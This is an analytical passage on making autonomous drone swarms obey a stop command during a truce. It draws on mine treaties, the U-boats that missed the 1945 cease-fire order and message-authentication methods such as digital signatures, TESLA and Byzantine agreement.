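The military reply is that both sides now want the shooting to end, so the enemy will switch off its jammers and the recall order will get through. That works if the drone's receiver is still on, but a drone that has shut down its radio, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly had, would miss the order even with every jammer off. The claim that nobody can recall a cut-off unit therefore covers two very different designs. Keeping a receiver on doesn't reveal a drone's position as transmitting does, but it gives the enemy a way to send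 false orders.

With half an hour's notice, commanders could also stop launching drones at 11:30 and let the last batteries run down by noon. This would not work for a truce that takes effect immediately, or for aircraft that can fly for a day.

If a drone strikes at 12:05, the other side has to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Verbruggen warns that adversaries will find it even harder than operators to understand what a swarm is doing, and that misperception could escalate a conflict. The side that launched the drone may be unable to prove the strike was an accident, because weapons without a data link can leave few operator logs or video recordings. Small Wars Journal raises this problem for investigations of unlawful attacks, but it also applies to an accidental breach of a truce.

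The passengers in the coach had no say in whether anyone switched on the jammer. It would be unfair to them to argue, as a defender of such weapons could, that an enemy who jams a recall order has only itself to blame for what follows. That argument may be fair to the soldiers who run the jammer.

### The positions of governments and campaigners

British ministers are reconsidering whether people must always choose the targets, according to the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, since adversaries will not accept the same limits. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος adds that he sees no conflict with official policy. His stated reason would apply just as much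 when nobody is jamming a drone's link.

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, has taken a firmer line in a parliamentary answer. He said that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He also values autonomous weapons for contested areas, where that involvement is hardest to maintain. Britain has joined a consensus at the United Nations on preparing a new instrument for these weapons, but the instrument's legal form is undecided.

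In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, Schwencke (2026) takes the opposite side from Goncharuk. He describes the preference for a "human on the loop", a person who supervises the weapon and can override it, as "more than a normative one". Gayler's worry about machines that can't find their targets is a practical reason for that preference.

Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty and meaningful human control. Verity Coyle, its deputy director for crisis, conflict and arms, responds to the point about adversaries in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. She recalls that other states agreed to ban landmines and cluster munitions over the objections of some major powers, and argues that those powers eventually abide by such norms. Her remarks do not address jamming. A treaty that required human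 control would still have to specify what a weapon does when the person controlling it loses contact.

A rule about who chooses the targets would not settle whether a drone must obey a stop command. An operator could personally select all eight vehicles and then send quadcopters that nobody can call back. A quadcopter that picks its own target could still be built to stop on command at any moment. Britain could therefore keep its present rule in full and still buy quadcopters that can't be recalled.

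## What can be done about units that miss the command?

A unit that misses the command can keep attacking until it uses its weapon, runs out of power or is brought down. The danger it poses depends on how long it can keep going, how far it can travel in that time and what it carries. The total danger grows with the number of such units.

Suppose the 100 quadcopters take off at 11:45 and the operator orders a total stop at noon. All but five lock their weapons. Each of the five has one weapon and 15 minutes of charge left, so they can carry out at most five attacks, all before 12:15 if they stay in the air. The table compares one of them with an imaginary loitering munition and an imaginary drone boat.

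| Missed unit | Time left | Speed | Distance it can still travel | Area it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 15 minutes | 20 m/s | 18 km | 1,000 km² |
| Loitering munition | 2 hours | 30 m/s | 216 km | 147,000 km² |
| Boat | 3 days | 5 m/s | 1,300 km | 5.3 million km² of open sea |

No unit can search all the area it could reach. A quadcopter whose camera covers a strip 200 metres wide can inspect only 3.6 square kilometres in its last 15 minutes of flight, but nobody on the ground knows where that area will be.

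The boat is the slowest of the three, but any precaution against it has to last three days. It may also carry enough explosive to sink a ship, so one boat that misses the command could be worse than five quadcopters that do. But three days gives a navy a fair chance of finding the boat, while the quadcopters will run out of charge before most search aircraft could reach the area.

### Reaching the five by radio

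An operator sends a stop command, and five quadcopters don't respond. Three are behind a ridge, the fourth has a damaged antenna that picks up signals only from within 100 metres, and the fifth has a dead receiver. The operator knows that all five are silent but not why.

The quickest remedy is to repeat the command from another position. A second transmitter on a hill to the east has line of sight to most of the valley and reaches two of the three quadcopters behind the ridge within seconds. Driving the transmitter 2 kilometres to that hill at 15 metres a second would take 133 seconds, and each missed quadcopter could fly 2.7 kilometres in that time. The second transmitter therefore has to be in place before the swarm takes off.

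The operator can also send some of the 95 stopped quadcopters as relays, if the stop order left them in the air. A relay 3 kilometres from the last quadcopter behind the ridge takes 125 seconds to come within the 500-metre radio range if that quadcopter is circling. If it is flying straight away, the relay never gets closer, because both fly at the same speed.

The relays also need to be given an area to search, and that area grows from 4.5 square kilometres one minute after the last report to 18 after two minutes and 41 after three. A relay that reaches 500 metres to either side covers about 1.2 square kilometres a minute. Ten relays that start searching after one minute will have covered only 12 of the 18 square kilometres by the end of the second, and they fall further behind after that. Thirty relays would cover 36 square kilometres in that minute and would probably find the quadcopter,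 unless it moved back into an area they had already searched. For the quadcopter with the damaged antenna, the same search would take 150 relays, more than there are drones in the swarm.

So the radio remedies probably stop three of the five. They cannot stop the drone with the dead receiver, and they would not stop a working drone whose software had switched off its radio before the attack.

### Waiting, boundaries and warnings

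Waiting for the battery to run out works on any quadcopter, with or without a radio. Here, everyone nearby has to stay under cover until 12:15, while two armed quadcopters may still attack. With the loitering munition the wait would be two hours, and with the boat a port might have to close for three days. The explosive also stays on board after the battery runs out, so someone has to find the wreck and make it safe.

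A preset boundary limits where the attacks can happen, though it doesn't shorten the wait. If designers program each quadcopter to lock its weapon when it leaves a 4-by-4-kilometre box, the danger area shrinks from about 1,000 square kilometres to 16. Locking the weapon is better than turning back, which would keep an armed quadcopter inside the box. Like the bombers' turn-back point, the boundary needs no radio link but depends on navigation. If an enemy feeds the quadcopter false satellite signals, its software may calculate that it is inside the box when it is over the next town.

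The operator can also use the boundary to decide whom to warn. Someone in the middle of the box who walks at 1.5 metres a second needs 22 minutes to reach the nearest edge, and the batteries will be empty by then. The operator should therefore tell people to take cover rather than leave. Two hours might be enough to evacuate a village threatened by a loitering munition. For a boat that can roam for days, the operator should issue a notice to shipping. In wartime a warning also reveals where the swarm is, but an operator who has ordered a total stop has less reason to keep that secret.

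### Jamming, microwaves and gunfire

Jamming the swarm's own radios is the least useful remedy against a unit that has missed the command. If a quadcopter already receives nothing, more noise on the same frequencies makes no difference to it, but may block the repeated command from reaching the others. Jamming satellite navigation could throw the quadcopter off course, but it could also disable the boundary. Jamming the radios helps mainly when radio messages keep the units that missed the command dangerous, for example when a scout is sending them targets or an enemy has taken control of them.

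A high-power microwave weapon induces currents that disrupt or damage a drone's electronics, so it does not depend on the drone's radio link. Epirus (2025), an American company, announced that its Leonidas weapon had disabled all 61 drones in a demonstration at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025. According to the company, a single pulse brought down the last 49, which were of two types. Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus Leonidas destroys 49 drones in largest swarm test at Camp Atterbury* describes those 49 as the largest group that Leonidas had faced.

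These are a manufacturer's claims about an event it staged for invited guests. Unmanned Airspace reports that military observers from the United States and other countries attended, and that Axios said it was the only media organisation invited. Epirus's announcement says the demonstration took place within the site's range restrictions and was "optimized for in-person viewing". It gives no distances and doesn't say whether the 49 drones coordinated with one another or merely flew together.

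The 61 drones are also a smaller sample than they seem. By the company's description, Leonidas engaged them in seven separate engagements: two groups of three, three single drones, another group of three and finally the 49. A weapon that worked only two times in three would succeed seven times in a row about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but consistent with a fairly high failure rate.

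One of the smaller trials is the most relevant to an operator with missed units. Two drones flew close together, an audience member chose the one on the right, and Leonidas reportedly disabled it without affecting the other. In another trial, Epirus says, Leonidas brought a drone down inside a safe zone chosen beforehand. Both abilities would matter if the 95 quadcopters that obeyed the command were in the air with people underneath. But someone would still have to identify the missed quadcopters, and the two that remain could be kilometres apart and beyond the beam's range. The demonstration used the first-generation weapon from 2022. Epirus expects the version it unveiled in July 2025 to have more than double the range.

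Verbruggen considered decentralised swarms more robust against electromagnetic weapons because they have no single point of failure. That holds if the weapon disables only a few units and the rest take over. But if one pulse can disable a whole group, having no leader doesn't protect it, although spreading the units out might.

Shooting down a quadcopter that missed the command also works whether or not it can receive signals. Suppose each shot has a 70% chance of hitting. With two shots at each quadcopter, the chance of bringing down all five is 62%, rising to 83% if the radio remedies have left only two to shoot. The gunners also need to know which quadcopters to shoot, and a stopped one in the air looks the same as one that missed the command. Landing the stopped quadcopters once the operator no longer needs them as relays leaves fewer that the gunners could shoot by mistake. A quadcopter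 that is hit falls, possibly with a live explosive, so over a crowded street, waiting may be safer than shooting.

### What the law of mines requires

Governments have negotiated limits on weapons beyond anyone's control since at least 1907, when they drew up Hague Convention VIII on sea mines (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). The convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. If a state stops watching a minefield it laid, it must notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its mines.

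The treaty has large gaps. It applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, and states whose mines did not yet comply had to convert them only "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article on the treaty, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that it covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a passing ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their consistent practice.

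*Amended Protocol II* (Political Database of the Americas), a 1996 treaty on landmines and booby-traps, sets numerical limits on failure rates. Its strictest design rules cover remotely delivered mines, meaning those delivered by artillery, missiles, rockets or mortars, or dropped from aircraft. The technical annex requires that at most 10% of anti-personnel mines of this kind fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 100 out of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must therefore disable at least 99 of them.

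Anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand do not need a built-in time limit if they are in marked and protected minefields, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. A state can therefore limit either how long these mines work or who can reach them. A rule for swarms could offer the same choice and allow units without a time limit only where a state can keep civilians out.

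The mine treaties' limits would be too lax for a swarm. In the imaginary swarm of 100 quadcopters, ten could still be armed after the first deadline under the 10% rule, and an average of one every ten flights could still be armed after the final deadline under the one-in-1,000 rule. A stricter version might allow at most one unit in 100 to remain armed 60 seconds after losing contact with its operator, and at most one in 10,000 after five minutes. For the same swarm, that would be an average of at most one armed quadcopter per flight after a minute, and one per 100 flights after five minutes.

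The Hague treaty's one-hour limit is longer than the quadcopters can fly, and it would let the loitering munition travel 108 kilometres. A mine that drifts at half a metre a second covers 1.8 kilometres in an hour. To keep each unit within that distance, the limit would have to be 90 seconds for the quadcopter, one minute for the loitering munition and six minutes for the boat. Comparing distances still understates the difference between mines and drones, because a drone can search for a target, while a mine explodes only if a ship touches it.

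Fixed failure rates also rely on mines failing more or less independently. If a shared software fault prevents all 100 quadcopters' weapons from locking during one flight in 1,000, the average is still one failure per 1,000 units, but all 100 are armed on that flight. A rule for swarms would need to limit both the average failure rate and the chance of many units failing together.

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that an enemy could trigger a swarm's time limit by jamming. The limit would run from loss of contact, whereas the landmine protocol counts from the day the mine is laid, so an enemy can't bring the deadline forward. Expiring permissions face the same objection, and the mine treaties don't address it. The Hague rule on torpedoes avoids the problem because it applies only after the weapon has missed. A similar rule could require a loitering munition to become harmless if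 it misses or runs out of power. Armed forces would lose very little by accepting that, and people who later found the wreck would be much safer.

### The U-boats that missed an order to cease fire

On 4 May 1945 Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, ordered all German U-boats to cease hostilities. Stephen Roskill, in the British official history quoted by Hoheisel-Huxmann (2000) in *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511*, times the broadcast at 3:14 p.m. and counts 45 U-boats in the Atlantic. He writes that many did not receive the order, some crews received it but ignored it, and only eight U-boats obeyed at once. According to *H-047-1*, a US Navy account by Naval History and Heritage Command, Dönitz instead sent the order that evening, to take effect at 8 a.m. the next day. He meant it as a gesture of good faith while he was still negotiating Germany's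 surrender.

At 17:40 on 5 May, U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island and killed 12 men. American ships hunted the submarine through the night and sank it with its whole crew, so no war diary survives to show what its commander, Helmut Frömsdorf, had heard.

Hamilton, in *A Re-evaluation of U-853’s Final War Patrol*, argues that the submarine's commander probably never received the order. U-853 had a snorkel, an air mast that let it run its diesel engines under water. Crews who used one for weeks had trouble with their radios, and in November 1944 German commanders had warned that long snorkel cruises wore out the aerials. Reception also got worse with depth, and Hamilton thinks that U-853 spent much of 5 May on the seabed. After the attack, witnesses on a passing freighter saw the submarine surface and its crew bring out what looked like a yellow inflatable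 raft. Hamilton believes it was a balloon for lifting an aerial. That is plausible, but a balloon would be evidence only of radio trouble, not of which messages had got through.

The Naval History and Heritage Command also considers it more likely that the order never arrived. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island’s Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* leaves open whether Frömsdorf received the order and whether he wilfully ignored it.

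On 7 May U-1023 sank a Norwegian minesweeper off the south coast of England, killing 22 men. The same day U-2336 sank two freighters in the Firth of Forth, in Scotland, killing nine. *Emil Klusmeier*, a record of the U-2336 commander's patrols, lists both ships and shows that he reached Kiel a week later. Hamilton says U-530 fired at ships off North America on 4, 6 and 7 May and missed every time.

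A report by the commander of another submarine, U-2326, makes it more plausible that U-2336 also missed the order. Both submarines were the same small type and operated in the same waters within days of each other. In U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, the commander writes that it was "almost impossible to receive anything", submerged or on the surface. On 9 May, the day after Germany's surrender took effect, he was still stalking ships, and he let one escort go only because it was too close to fire at. Just after midnight he heard of the surrender from Norwegian radio. He doubted the news but let a large convoy pass two hours later. Complete instructions reached him only on the night of 11 May, a week after Dönitz's order. As a captured officer, he had a motive to blame his radio, but no obvious reason to claim falsely that he had kept hunting ships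 after the surrender.

Other crews heard the news but did not trust it. The crew of U-234 first learned of the surrender after surfacing on 10 May, and their commander suspected an Allied trick until another U-boat commander confirmed the message. Dönitz's order did stop some attacks. The commander of U-2511 said he received it, later approached a British cruiser and only pretended to fire. The historian Axel Niestlé thinks this encounter was impossible, while Hoheisel-Huxmann considers the evidence too uncertain to rule it out.

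### A strike during a pause

A torpedo does the same damage whether its crew missed the order to stop or ignored it. For decades, writers described the attack on *Black Point* as the rash act of Frömsdorf, a 24-year-old in search of a medal. Hamilton argues that his tactics followed standing orders and that three other commanders sent against North America were only 23. Even with the decoded German radio traffic, historians can't say for certain what he knew. A government whose soldiers had just been hit by a drone five minutes into a truce would have far less evidence and far less time to judge it.

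The government's judgement of whether a strike was deliberate would depend on how likely it thought an accident was. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the other side will break the truce with a deliberate strike in the first 15 minutes, and otherwise a 10% chance that a drone that missed the command will strike. After a strike, the probability that it was deliberate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. If the other side had convinced everyone that its swarm almost always stops, and the chance of an accident seemed to be only 1%, the government would put that probability at 84%. A force that exaggerates how reliably it can stop a swarm therefore makes its own accidents more likely to be mistaken for deliberate attacks.

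The attack on *Black Point* did not prevent the German surrender, which General Alfred Jodl signed a day and a half later. But Germany had already lost the war, and the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender. A similar attack might end a ceasefire between two sides that could both resume fighting.

Units that have obeyed can also come under attack. On 9 May U-1009 reported its position as the surrender terms required, and that afternoon a British aircraft attacked it by mistake, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Troops on the ground could make the same mistake with a hovering quadcopter whose weapon is locked, because they can't see the lock. If they shot it down, its owner might see that as a breach of the truce.

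A partial remedy is to warn the other side about missing units, much as the Hague treaty requires notice of danger zones. At noon the operator's side could report that five armed quadcopters are missing, can't leave a certain box, and will be out of charge by 12:15. The other side could then more easily accept a strike inside the box at 12:10 as an accident, and nobody could blame a strike at 12:30 on the missing quadcopters, provided they had stayed in the air. A notice for missing boats would have to cover three days and a large stretch of sea, which the other side might reasonably refuse to tolerate.

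Such a notice could also be cover for a deliberate attack at 12:10. The wreck might help settle the matter if the quadcopter's memory held the number of the last order it received, which would show whether the stop order arrived. But the other side would have to believe that nobody had written the number there beforehand.

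## How can a swarm obey a real stop command and refuse a forged one?

Every extra transmitter or relay that helps a stop command reach missed units also gives an enemy another sender to imitate. If a quadcopter obeys any stop message, as the Army's test drones did with their unauthenticated one-byte commands, anyone with the right radio can end the attack. But a quadcopter whose software requires a lot of proof may reject a genuine order because part of the proof was lost in transmission.

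### Which mistake costs more

Let F be the harm from obeying a false stop order and T the harm from ignoring a genuine one. If an order is genuine with probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from obeying it and p × T from ignoring it. Obeying therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + T). The table uses invented values for F and T, in arbitrary units, to show how this threshold changes.

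| Setting | Result of obeying a false stop | Result of ignoring a true stop | F | T | Obey if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | The team loses an hour | A drone flies off the range towards a town | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Patrol | Nobody watches the area for a few minutes | A drone attacks a fishing boat | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Attack | The attack fails and troops who relied on it are in danger | Drones hit the coach | 500 | 500 | 50% |

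On the test range, a quadcopter should obey even an order that is probably forged. During an attack, with these figures, it should obey only if the order is more likely to be genuine than not. The enemy also has the most reason to send forged orders during an attack, so p falls just as the threshold rises. If the enemy learns that the swarm obeys doubtful orders, it will send more forged ones.

The threshold depends on who weighs the harms. A commander who counted only losses on their own side might set T near zero during an attack, and the quadcopters would then ignore any doubtful stop command. The threshold also depends on the safe state. Locking a weapon for ten seconds does far less harm than self-destructing, so a designer can let the quadcopters lock their weapons on weaker evidence than they need for landing or self-destructing.

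### Signing the order

A digital signature helps a quadcopter's software distinguish a real order from a forged one. The operator's station uses a private key to compute a signature from the text of the order. Each quadcopter carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the order.

A signature made with the common ECDSA scheme adds only 64 bytes to an order. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA, and the schemes designed to resist such an attack produce longer signatures. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) lists 752 bytes for one such scheme, Falcon-512, and 2,420 for another, ML-DSA-44. Among the quantum-resistant schemes chosen as standards, only Falcon-512 has a signature that fits in a single network packet, according to *Byzantine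 Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (2026).

A stop order with a longer signature is more likely to be lost, because it takes more packets and all of them must arrive. Suppose the order takes 20 bytes, the swarm's radio sends 100-byte packets, and each packet has a 90% chance of arriving. An order signed with ECDSA fits in one packet, so it arrives 90% of the time. With Falcon-512 it needs eight packets and arrives in full only 43% of the time. With ML-DSA-44 it needs 25 packets and arrives in full 7% of the time. An error-correcting code can fix this by letting the swarm recover the order from any 25 of 35 packets. The ML-DSA-44 order then gets through more than 99.9% of the time, but the station has to send 35 packets, compared with one for ECDSA.

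Protection against quantum computers is less urgent for stop orders than for secrets. An enemy can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it in ten years, but a signature forged in ten years can't affect today's flights. The protection does matter for drones that will still be in service by then.

A method that needs less computation is to give the station and all 100 quadcopters the same secret key, which they use to compute a short code for each message. But a receiver that can check such a code can also produce one, as Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) point out in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*. An enemy who took the key from one captured quadcopter could command the other 99. If each quadcopter had its own key instead, the order would have to carry 100 codes, or 3,200 bytes at 32 bytes each.

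### Releasing the key after the order

TESLA keeps the cheap codes but prevents receivers from forging them, because the sender reveals each key only after it has stopped using it. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has used TESLA together with digital signatures since July 2025. For a 30-minute flight, with a new key every second, it could work as follows:

1. Before take-off, the station picks a random key number 1,800. From this it computes key 1,799 with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and continues down to key 0. Every quadcopter carries key 0.
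2. In second 600 the operator orders a stop. The station broadcasts the order with a code computed from key 600, which only the station knows.
3. Each quadcopter's software checks its clock. If the station cannot yet have released key 600, the software stores the order. Otherwise it drops the order, because anyone might have made the code.
4. A second later the station broadcasts key 600. The software applies the one-way function 600 times and should arrive at key 0. It then checks the code and carries out the order.

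A quadcopter that misses key 600 can compute it from any later key. The main drawback is the wait of about a second, during which a quadcopter flies 20 metres. *CABBA* (2023), which adapts TESLA to aircraft position broadcasts, notes that the wait can vary because the items needed for the check may arrive in any order.

TESLA also needs clocks whose error stays within a known limit. If a quadcopter's clock runs further behind than the designers allowed for, its software may accept an order forged with a key that is already public. The software also drops a genuine stop if slow relays take two seconds to carry it across the mesh, because the stop then arrives after its key has been released. The station could wait three seconds before releasing each key, but then every stop would take at least three seconds, or 60 metres of flight.

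Perrig and colleagues mention that a receiver can act on a message before checking it, provided it can undo the action. A quadcopter could lock its weapon as soon as the order arrives and unlock it a second later if the code proves false. The brief lock would hardly matter on patrol. In an attack, repeated false orders could keep the weapon locked, so the commander might prefer that the quadcopter wait for the key and check the order before locking.

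TESLA needed much less computing time and message space than signatures in a recent test. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) used TESLA to protect the identity and position messages that American rules require drones to broadcast. On a small chip of a type common in such transmitters, computing a TESLA code took 10 milliseconds, while computing a signature took 1.2 seconds. TESLA added 68 bytes to each message, while the signature alone took 139.

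The comparison favours TESLA much less for stop commands. In Veara and colleagues' system, the drone sends and must sign the messages, whereas a stop order comes from the operator's station, which can have a far faster computer. Veara and colleagues also chose an unusually strong signature to match the strength of the code, and an ordinary ECDSA signature is slightly shorter than TESLA's 68 bytes. For a rare and urgent message, a signature that the quadcopter can check on arrival therefore seems the better choice. TESLA suits messages that drones send every second, such as position reports.

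### A genuine order from yesterday

A valid signature proves who issued an order, but not when. If someone records a stop command and transmits it again later, the signature is still correct. Engineers call this a replay. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that a drone cannot distinguish a replayed command from a new one without sequence numbers or another freshness check. It adds that a command recorded on one radio link can be replayed on another.

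The order numbers that keep a late attack order from overriding a stop also protect against replayed orders, as long as the signature covers the number. Otherwise anyone could put a new number on an old order. The signature should also cover which flight and units the order is for, so that order 42 from Monday's flight won't work on Tuesday and an order to ten quadcopters can't halt the other 90.

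Time stamps can also expose a replay, and they don't require the software to remember earlier orders, but a wrong clock can again make it reject a genuine stop. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) uses a third method, in which the two sides exchange fresh random numbers and build them into their messages. This works well for setting up a link before take-off, but in an emergency the station would have to complete an exchange with each of the 100 quadcopters, and a quadcopter with a broken transmitter could not take part.

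### What a captured drone gives away

An enemy who captures a quadcopter may be able to read its memory, which contains the station's public key if the swarm uses signatures, or key 0 and the keys the station has already released if the swarm uses TESLA. None of these helps anyone forge the operator's orders. But the quadcopter also needs a secret of its own to sign reports such as "weapon locked", and the enemy could use that secret to pose as the quadcopter.

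*A Lightweight Authentication and Key Agreement Protocol Design for FANET* (2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid storing such secrets by using physical unclonable functions, circuits whose tiny manufacturing differences serve as a fingerprint. This should help against an enemy who copies a captured drone's memory, but perhaps less against one who keeps the drone running, because its fingerprint circuit still works.

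The operator can also tell the other drones to stop trusting a captured one. In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), the ground station adds the captured drone to a list and broadcasts a signed message naming it. The other drones check the signature and record the name. When the station next changes the group's key for encrypting broadcasts, it leaves out the captured drone, which can then no longer read the broadcasts.

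A healthy quadcopter behind a ridge can miss both messages. If it misses the first, it continues to trust the captured drone. If it misses the change of key, it can't read later encrypted broadcasts, including a stop order. The station should therefore sign stop orders but send them unencrypted. An enemy could then learn that the swarm is stopping, but that matters less than reaching every unit that has the public key.

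### Units that send false messages

A unit compromised by a fault or enemy control can still sign false reports. It may report that its weapon is locked but keep flying, or give two neighbours different accounts of the same order. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes identifying compromised units by their behaviour over time. This could expose a unit that keeps reporting wrong positions, but it would give no warning of one that behaves well until the operator orders a stop.

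In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many traitorous units a group can tolerate. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group needs at least 3m + 1 generals to tolerate m traitors.

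An operator's station and two quadcopters cannot guarantee agreement on an order if one of the three may be faulty or compromised. Suppose the station sends quadcopter 1 an order to stop, and quadcopter 2 reports that the station told it to continue. Either quadcopter 2's report is false or the station sent two different orders, and quadcopter 1 cannot tell which. If the report is false, quadcopter 1 must obey the station and stop, so it has to stop in both cases. By the same reasoning, a quadcopter that receives "continue" directly from the station has to continue. A faulty or compromised station can therefore make two healthy quadcopters do opposite things by sending them different orders.

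A station and 100 quadcopters make 101 generals, so in principle they can cope with 33 traitors. But Lamport and colleagues' method requires many messages, because the lieutenants repeatedly tell one another what they have heard, in one more round than the number of traitors to be tolerated. Tolerating one traitor takes up to 9,900 messages, two up to about 970,000, and three up to about 94 million. They expected that combining messages could reduce these numbers, but that many messages would still be needed.

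Signatures remove the two-thirds limit. Quadcopter 2 can no longer forge an order from the station, and a station that issued two conflicting orders would have signed both. The healthy units pass on every signed order they receive, so they end up with the same set and apply the same rule to it. A swarm's rule could be to lock the weapon whenever two conflicting orders carry the same number. Lamport and colleagues prove that this kind of method works with any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another through other loyal generals. A compromised relay can still block a stop order, so the swarm also needs routes that avoid it.

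### Discarding the most extreme values

Units in a swarm also have to agree on numbers, such as a common height or heading. They can do this by repeatedly averaging their values with their neighbours', but a single unit that never changes its value can draw the whole group to that value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied a simple defence in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). If up to F units may be compromised, each unit looks at its neighbours' values and discards the F highest of those above its own and the F lowest of those below. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value.

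Suppose a quadcopter is flying at 100 metres and its neighbours report 96, 98, 101, 103 and 500 metres. A plain average of all six values is 166 metres. With F = 1, the software discards 500 and 96 and gets 100.5 metres. The compromised neighbour could still pull the average up slightly by reporting 103, but the healthy units' values always stay within their starting range.

The method needs a well-connected network. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of eight units in two groups of four, where each unit hears the other three in its own group and two in the other. If the groups start with different values and F is 2, every unit discards the two values from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no unit is compromised. For compromised units that send the same value to all their neighbours, they prove an exact condition for agreement. For any two groups with no units in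 common, either every unit in one of the groups must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 units across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group.

This filter would be dangerous for stop orders. Suppose "stop" counts as 1 and "continue" as 0, and only two units on the edge of the swarm have received the order. Their neighbours will discard the two 1s as extreme values. Because a genuine stop order starts out as a rare message, it has to bypass any averaging.

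### Should a swarm vote on a stop?

Voting would prevent one unit that received a false order from halting the others, but it can also block a real stop. Suppose each quadcopter locks its weapon only after 67 of the 100 have confirmed the stop. Up to 66 compromised units could not produce a false stop without help from healthy ones. But if 34 units are compromised or out of contact, a real stop fails everywhere, even though 66 quadcopters have received it. A group of ten cut-off quadcopters could never collect 67 votes. If each quadcopter obeyed the order without waiting for votes, all 66 would stop.

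A vote also takes time. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) tested how robots can agree on what they observe, and found that attacks by one or two robots lengthened the process by less than half. If a vote normally took two seconds, such an attack could stretch it to almost three, and a quadcopter could fly nearly 60 metres before it locked its weapon.

A signed stop order that each quadcopter obeys alone is clearly better than one the swarm must vote on, because the vote adds hardly any protection. Every healthy quadcopter rejects an order with a bad signature, so no vote is needed. If the enemy has stolen the private key, the forged order passes the check on every healthy quadcopter, and they all vote for it. A vote helps only when a few quadcopters make a mistake, such as accepting a bad signature because of a memory fault. Without a vote, those few would stop and the swarm would lose a few per cent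 of its strength.

The case for voting is stronger when the alarm comes from the quadcopters' own cameras. Suppose ten quadcopters are near a missile launcher, and the software on each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a coach. If one alarm is enough to stop the attack, they will spare the launcher 40% of the time. Requiring three alarms reduces that to about 1%. But suppose the vehicle is a coach and only two quadcopters can see it clearly, each with a 90% chance of recognising it. If three alarms are required, they will stop the attack only 28% of the time, because at least one alarm has to come from a quadcopter that can't see the coach clearly and raises the alarm by accident.

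These figures also assume that each quadcopter judges independently. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that honest drones may adopt what appears to be the majority view, so a few false reports can mislead many of them. A better rule would let one alarm suspend the attack on that vehicle for a few seconds while the software asks the operator, and would limit how often the same quadcopter can trigger a suspension. The designers still have to decide what happens when the suspension ends if there is no link to the operator.

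### Who may stop the swarm and who may restart it

The control station holds the private key, so an enemy who takes over the station can issue any order. A threshold signature reduces this risk by dividing the key among several stations and requiring a set number of them to act together to produce a valid signature. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) presents such signatures for small devices and uses drones with several control stations as an example. The table assumes three stations, each with an independent 95% chance of working when needed and an independent 1% chance of being under enemy control.

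| Stations that must approve | Chance that a true order can go out | Chance that the enemy can issue a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 3% |
| Two | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| Three | 86% | 0.0001% |

Stopping and restarting need different approval rules. A false restart can kill people, while a brief delay in restarting usually does little harm, so it makes sense to require two approvals to restart. Delay matters more for a stop, because each quadcopter flies another 200 metres if the second person takes ten seconds to answer. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may handle or release one alone, also guards against unauthorised use. Applying it to stop orders would endanger the people under attack by making the attack harder to stop. One approval should be enough to lock the weapons, but self-destruction could require two because it is irreversible.

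Separate keys make this division safer. If one key can only lock weapons and another is needed to unlock them, many people can hold the locking key, including a safety officer or an infantry platoon near the target. An enemy who stole it could interrupt the attack but not redirect it. The interruption could still cause heavy losses, and every extra holder adds to the risk. With ten holders and a 1% chance of theft from each, the chance that the enemy has a locking key is almost 10%.

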